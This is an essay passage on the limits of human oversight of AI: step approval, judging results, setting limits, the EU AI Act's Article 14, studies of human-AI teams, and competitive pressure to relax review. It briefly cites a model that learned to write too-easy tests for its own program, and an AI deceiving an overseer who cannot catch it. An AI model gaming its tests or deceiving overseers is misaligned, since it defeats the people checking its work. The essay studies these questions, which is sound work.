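Yudkowsky had already criticised the question-answering design in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He argued that even a system that only answers questions needs goals, because it must decide which information to gather and which lines of thought to pursue. Karnofsky found this vague, and it doesn't show that a system capable of powerful search must also aim to act on the world. Yudkowsky's point about side effects is harder to answer. People can't simply forbid a machine to affect the world except through its answers, because even a spinning hard drive slightly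 moves nearby objects, so somebody has to define which effects count. He also asks whether the system would warn people about consequences they had not asked about. If it would not, they have to think of every important question themselves.

### Approving each step

Someone who approves each step must be able to check it before the machine goes on. This is practical for a few slow decisions, such as whether to grant a large loan. But if a software agent takes 1,000 steps at two seconds each, it finishes in about half an hour, and a person who spends a minute checking each step would add nearly 17 hours. Yudkowsky observes that most software has always run without human approval. Computers reassign memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture automatically, because human advice would not be worth the effort of getting it.

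People can also approve every step correctly and still miss their combined effect. An accountant who sees one bank transfer at a time can confirm that each has the right name and amount, but may not notice that fifty of them have moved the company's reserves into one risky investment.

Reviewing only the steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or sending money, would save time, but someone must decide in advance which steps those are. Karnofsky suggested that people at first review a tool's proposals for collecting more data, then skip particular reviews once it was clear that those steps worked as intended. This is sensible if later proposals resemble the earlier ones, but a more capable tool may propose things that nobody has reviewed before.

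### Judging the results

People can judge a result without understanding how it was produced, as long as they can recognise a good one. *What Success Might Look Like*, an essay about a future with superintelligent AI, describes a chief executive named Alice who can't follow her company's research. Her AI assistant shows her how the work will affect people and which decisions she has to make. The essay compares her to a consumer, who can usually tell when a product doesn't work.

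The essay assumes that researchers already know how to give AI systems the right goals. In its story, a human official also questions the assistant regularly, but he could not catch an AI that was trying to deceive him, so people rely on other AI systems to detect deception.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes how judging by results could fail even when no one intends to deceive. He imagines the memoirs of humans who serve ants. In one, the humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater near a colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them beside the colonies and spear them, usually before the anteaters have eaten many ants. Ants who counted dead anteaters would think their protectors had never done better. They have no concept of a farm, so they would not know what else to look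 for.

People could do better than the ants by measuring several things, including how many ants die. But they have to choose the measures and notice a problem while they can still reverse it.

### Setting goals and limits

People can set a goal without knowing how to reach it, but they have to describe it in terms that still make sense for everything the machine might do. Conitzer argues that people would lose the ability to describe goals this way if AI became as superior to them as they are to ants, because it would have options that they could never have imagined and that human concepts would describe poorly. He sets aside whether such an AI would obey.

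People have faced a mild version of this problem with their own inventions. Doctors once had little trouble deciding when a patient was dead, because breathing, heartbeat and brain function stopped at almost the same time. Then ventilators began to keep hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, and an instruction to keep a patient alive no longer had a clear meaning. A Harvard committee was able to propose a new definition of death in 1968 because its members understood what a ventilator does.

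The ants in Conitzer's memoirs have no such understanding. He considers several limits the ants might place on humans, partly by imagining that a deadly fungus infects the colonies.

| What the ants allow | What happens |
|---|---|
| Humans may only give information | They can tell ants where food is but can't explain infectious disease, and the fungus spreads |
| Humans may take only actions that ants recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not develop a drug, and many colonies collapse |
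| Humans may do anything except change what ants hold sacred | They protect the anthills and take over other planets to do so, but the ants can never leave Earth |
| Humans must do what ants would want if they understood more | A human council argues over what that is, and sends some ants off at close to the speed of light |

Under the first two limits, the ants keep some control but lose most of the humans' help. Under the last limit, the humans can help freely, but they also make all the important decisions.

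Conitzer accepts that his argument may not apply to less capable AI systems. If an AI understood every subject only about as well as a gifted person could understand one after a lifetime of study, people could still make useful decisions with a lot of effort and help. He doubts that progress will stop there, partly because humans evolved so recently that it would be surprising if they were already close to the limit of intelligence.

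The comparison with ants depends on much of what Deutsch denies, because ants have no language in which to ask what a fungus is. But it does illustrate a real choice. If people can't understand an option, they must either forbid it, and lose whatever good it would do, or let the machine decide whether they would want it. Forbidding it is reasonable if familiar options already bring large benefits, and Conitzer accepts that people might settle for that.

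### What governments require of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act mainly gives people the role of monitoring and overriding a system. Its oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and border control. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires a provider to design the system so that its overseers can understand what it can and can't do, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this two-person rule for police and border authorities if they consider it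 disproportionate.

Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it that summer. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of other products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The law does not require overseers to reproduce a system's reasoning. A doctor can know that a program often misses small tumours without knowing how it finds large ones. But to override the program at the right moments, the doctor needs some independent way to tell when it is wrong, and no law can guarantee that one exists. Overseers can also be aware of automation bias without overcoming it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find no explanation in the law's history for why it names only this bias. They also argue that the causes of the bias don't match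 the way the law divides responsibility between the companies that provide systems and the organisations that use them. For example, a provider can design a clear warning, but a hospital decides how many scans a doctor must review in an hour.

Military commitments are much vaguer. After talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) gives the Chinese account, which was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

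An officer could be "involved" by choosing a target, approving a strike, or only watching with the power to abort it. In 2024 the White House published a narrower understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi that at least specified which decision a person has to make: humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### How well people perform

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that the policies assume people can do this, though the evidence suggests they can't. He thinks the policies can do harm by making a faulty system look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. Green would first require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight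 works. The public would then review the agency's case before it could adopt the system. Green's proposal is a good test of any rule about humans in the loop, though it can't be applied to an emergency that nobody has rehearsed.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments to compare people working with AI to people and AI working separately. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at a task and to worsen them when the AI was better.

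For example, in one task people identified birds in photographs correctly 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, while together they reached 90 percent. In another, people judged correctly whether hotel reviews were fake 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached only 69 percent.

A weaker overseer can make a machine's results worse. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the machine is right 95 percent of the time, the person is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Out of every 100 questions, they disagree on 23 on average, and the person is right on only 4 of those. Always overriding the machine would lower accuracy from 95 percent to 80, while overriding it on only those 4 questions would raise accuracy to 99. An overseer therefore needs to know when their own judgement is better, which is a different skill from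 being good at the task.

People may be able to learn that skill. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. In a typical experiment, people answered about 30 questions in one session, without practice, and never found out whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 publications included a condition in which people learned the correct answer after each question.

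The measure is the difference, in standard deviations, between the combined score and the better of the two separate scores. The combination was worse by 0.17 without feedback and better by 0.12 with it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with a loss of 0.31 without feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it, although the gain is also uncertain. A plausible reason is that an explanation makes advice more convincing whether or not it is right, and feedback helps people learn when to believe it.

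Berger and colleagues caution that their results are correlational. No experiment assigned some people to receive feedback and others to go without it, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The case for feedback is still good for work where the right answer is soon known, such as forecasting tomorrow's demand for electricity, but it is much weaker for a strategy whose results take years to appear. People in these experiments may also have learned when to defer to the machine, which would improve their scores without helping them check advice on a new kind of problem.

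Bad AI advice can mislead even people who have the knowledge to judge a case themselves. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already been trained to use AI. The doctors could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the recommendations. These doctors scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others.

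Relying on a machine may also weaken the skills needed to take over from it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI in colonoscopies (bowel examinations). The doctors found potentially precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so some other change, such as in the mix of patients, may explain the drop. If the AI was the cause, an overseer may become less able to take over after several years of relying on it.

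### The price of strategies people can follow

If people can't oversee a machine's best strategies, developers could restrict it to strategies that people can follow, or to ones they can check. The first restriction is much stricter. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still can't fully explain how they work. A rule that allowed only treatments people understood would have banned anaesthetics, even though people could test them.

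*MONA* (2025), by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a way to train such a restricted machine. Ordinary training can reward an early step for a success that comes much later, even if nobody can see how the step contributed. The new method bases each step's reward only on its immediate result and an overseer's judgement of where it will lead. In one experiment, a model wrote both a program and the tests for it. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy, and the new method prevented this.

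The method also keeps a machine from learning good steps if the overseer doesn't foresee their value. With this method, AlphaGo would have learned its famous move on the fifth line only if its overseers had seen some merit in such moves.

How much this reduces performance depends on the task. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment with school mathematics, training a model to write checkable solutions improved accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correct answers alone. The methods that people can memorise for the Rubik's Cube usually take more than twice as many moves as necessary, which doesn't matter to someone who just wants to solve it. In chess, the best human players are rated about 700 points below the engines. That gap probably overstates how much weaker an engine would be if it were restricted to moves a grandmaster can follow, because grandmasters can follow many moves they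 would not have found.

Limiting a machine to plans that people can follow can make its best plan worse, by an amount that depends on how many such plans there are and how good they tend to be. Suppose a machine examines a million plans whose quality follows a bell curve. The best will be about 4.9 standard deviations better than average. If people can follow only one plan in a thousand, and those plans are otherwise typical, the best of the remaining thousand will be about 3.2 standard deviations better than average. Ruling out 99.9 percent of the plans therefore loses only a third of the benefit. The loss will be much greater if the plans people can follow tend to be the worse ones. That seems likely in chess and poker, where much of the machines' strength comes from exact calculation, and less likely in engineering, where a design with fewer parts is often both easier to understand and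 more reliable.

### When rivals don't accept the restriction

A modest loss of performance may be acceptable until a competitor avoids it. By the usual rating formula, a chess program that gives up 100 rating points should score 36 percent against an otherwise equal program that gives up none. But if no games end in draws, its chance of winning at least half the games in a 100-game match is well under 1 percent. A hospital can accept a small disadvantage for the sake of safety because it isn't competing against an opponent, but a trading firm or an air force may not be able to.

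Waiting for people to approve each action adds to the disadvantage. A reader of *Dreams of Friendliness* warned that anyone who built an AI that only gave advice would probably be overrun by "a huge army of robots" from a developer with a different strategy. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will also become more intelligent than tools, because a system that acts can choose what to try and learn from the outcome. If so, a developer who keeps people in charge of every action gives up both speed and some future progress.

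In response to the argument that people would build agents to gain power over their rivals, Karnofsky said that anyone reckless enough to do so would probably ignore research on safe agents too, so the right response was to stop people from launching unsafe ones. But developers who aren't reckless may also relax restrictions. After a year without accidents, a company may trust its system enough to drop one review, and its competitors may then drop two. Another reader of *Dreams of Friendliness* thought that if developers could cooperate on safety at all, they could also agree to build only oracles. In *What Success Might Look Like*, an international institution polices companies whose staff stop trying to understand their AI systems because the effort slows them down.

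Such an institution would need to know whether people were exercising judgement. An inspector can confirm that a weapon won't fire until an officer presses a button, but the officer may have only two seconds to decide and no information except the machine's recommendation. Records of how long officers take to decide and how often they reject its recommendation would be better evidence. Armed forces have good reason to keep those records from a rival, because the records would also reveal how quickly the force can respond.
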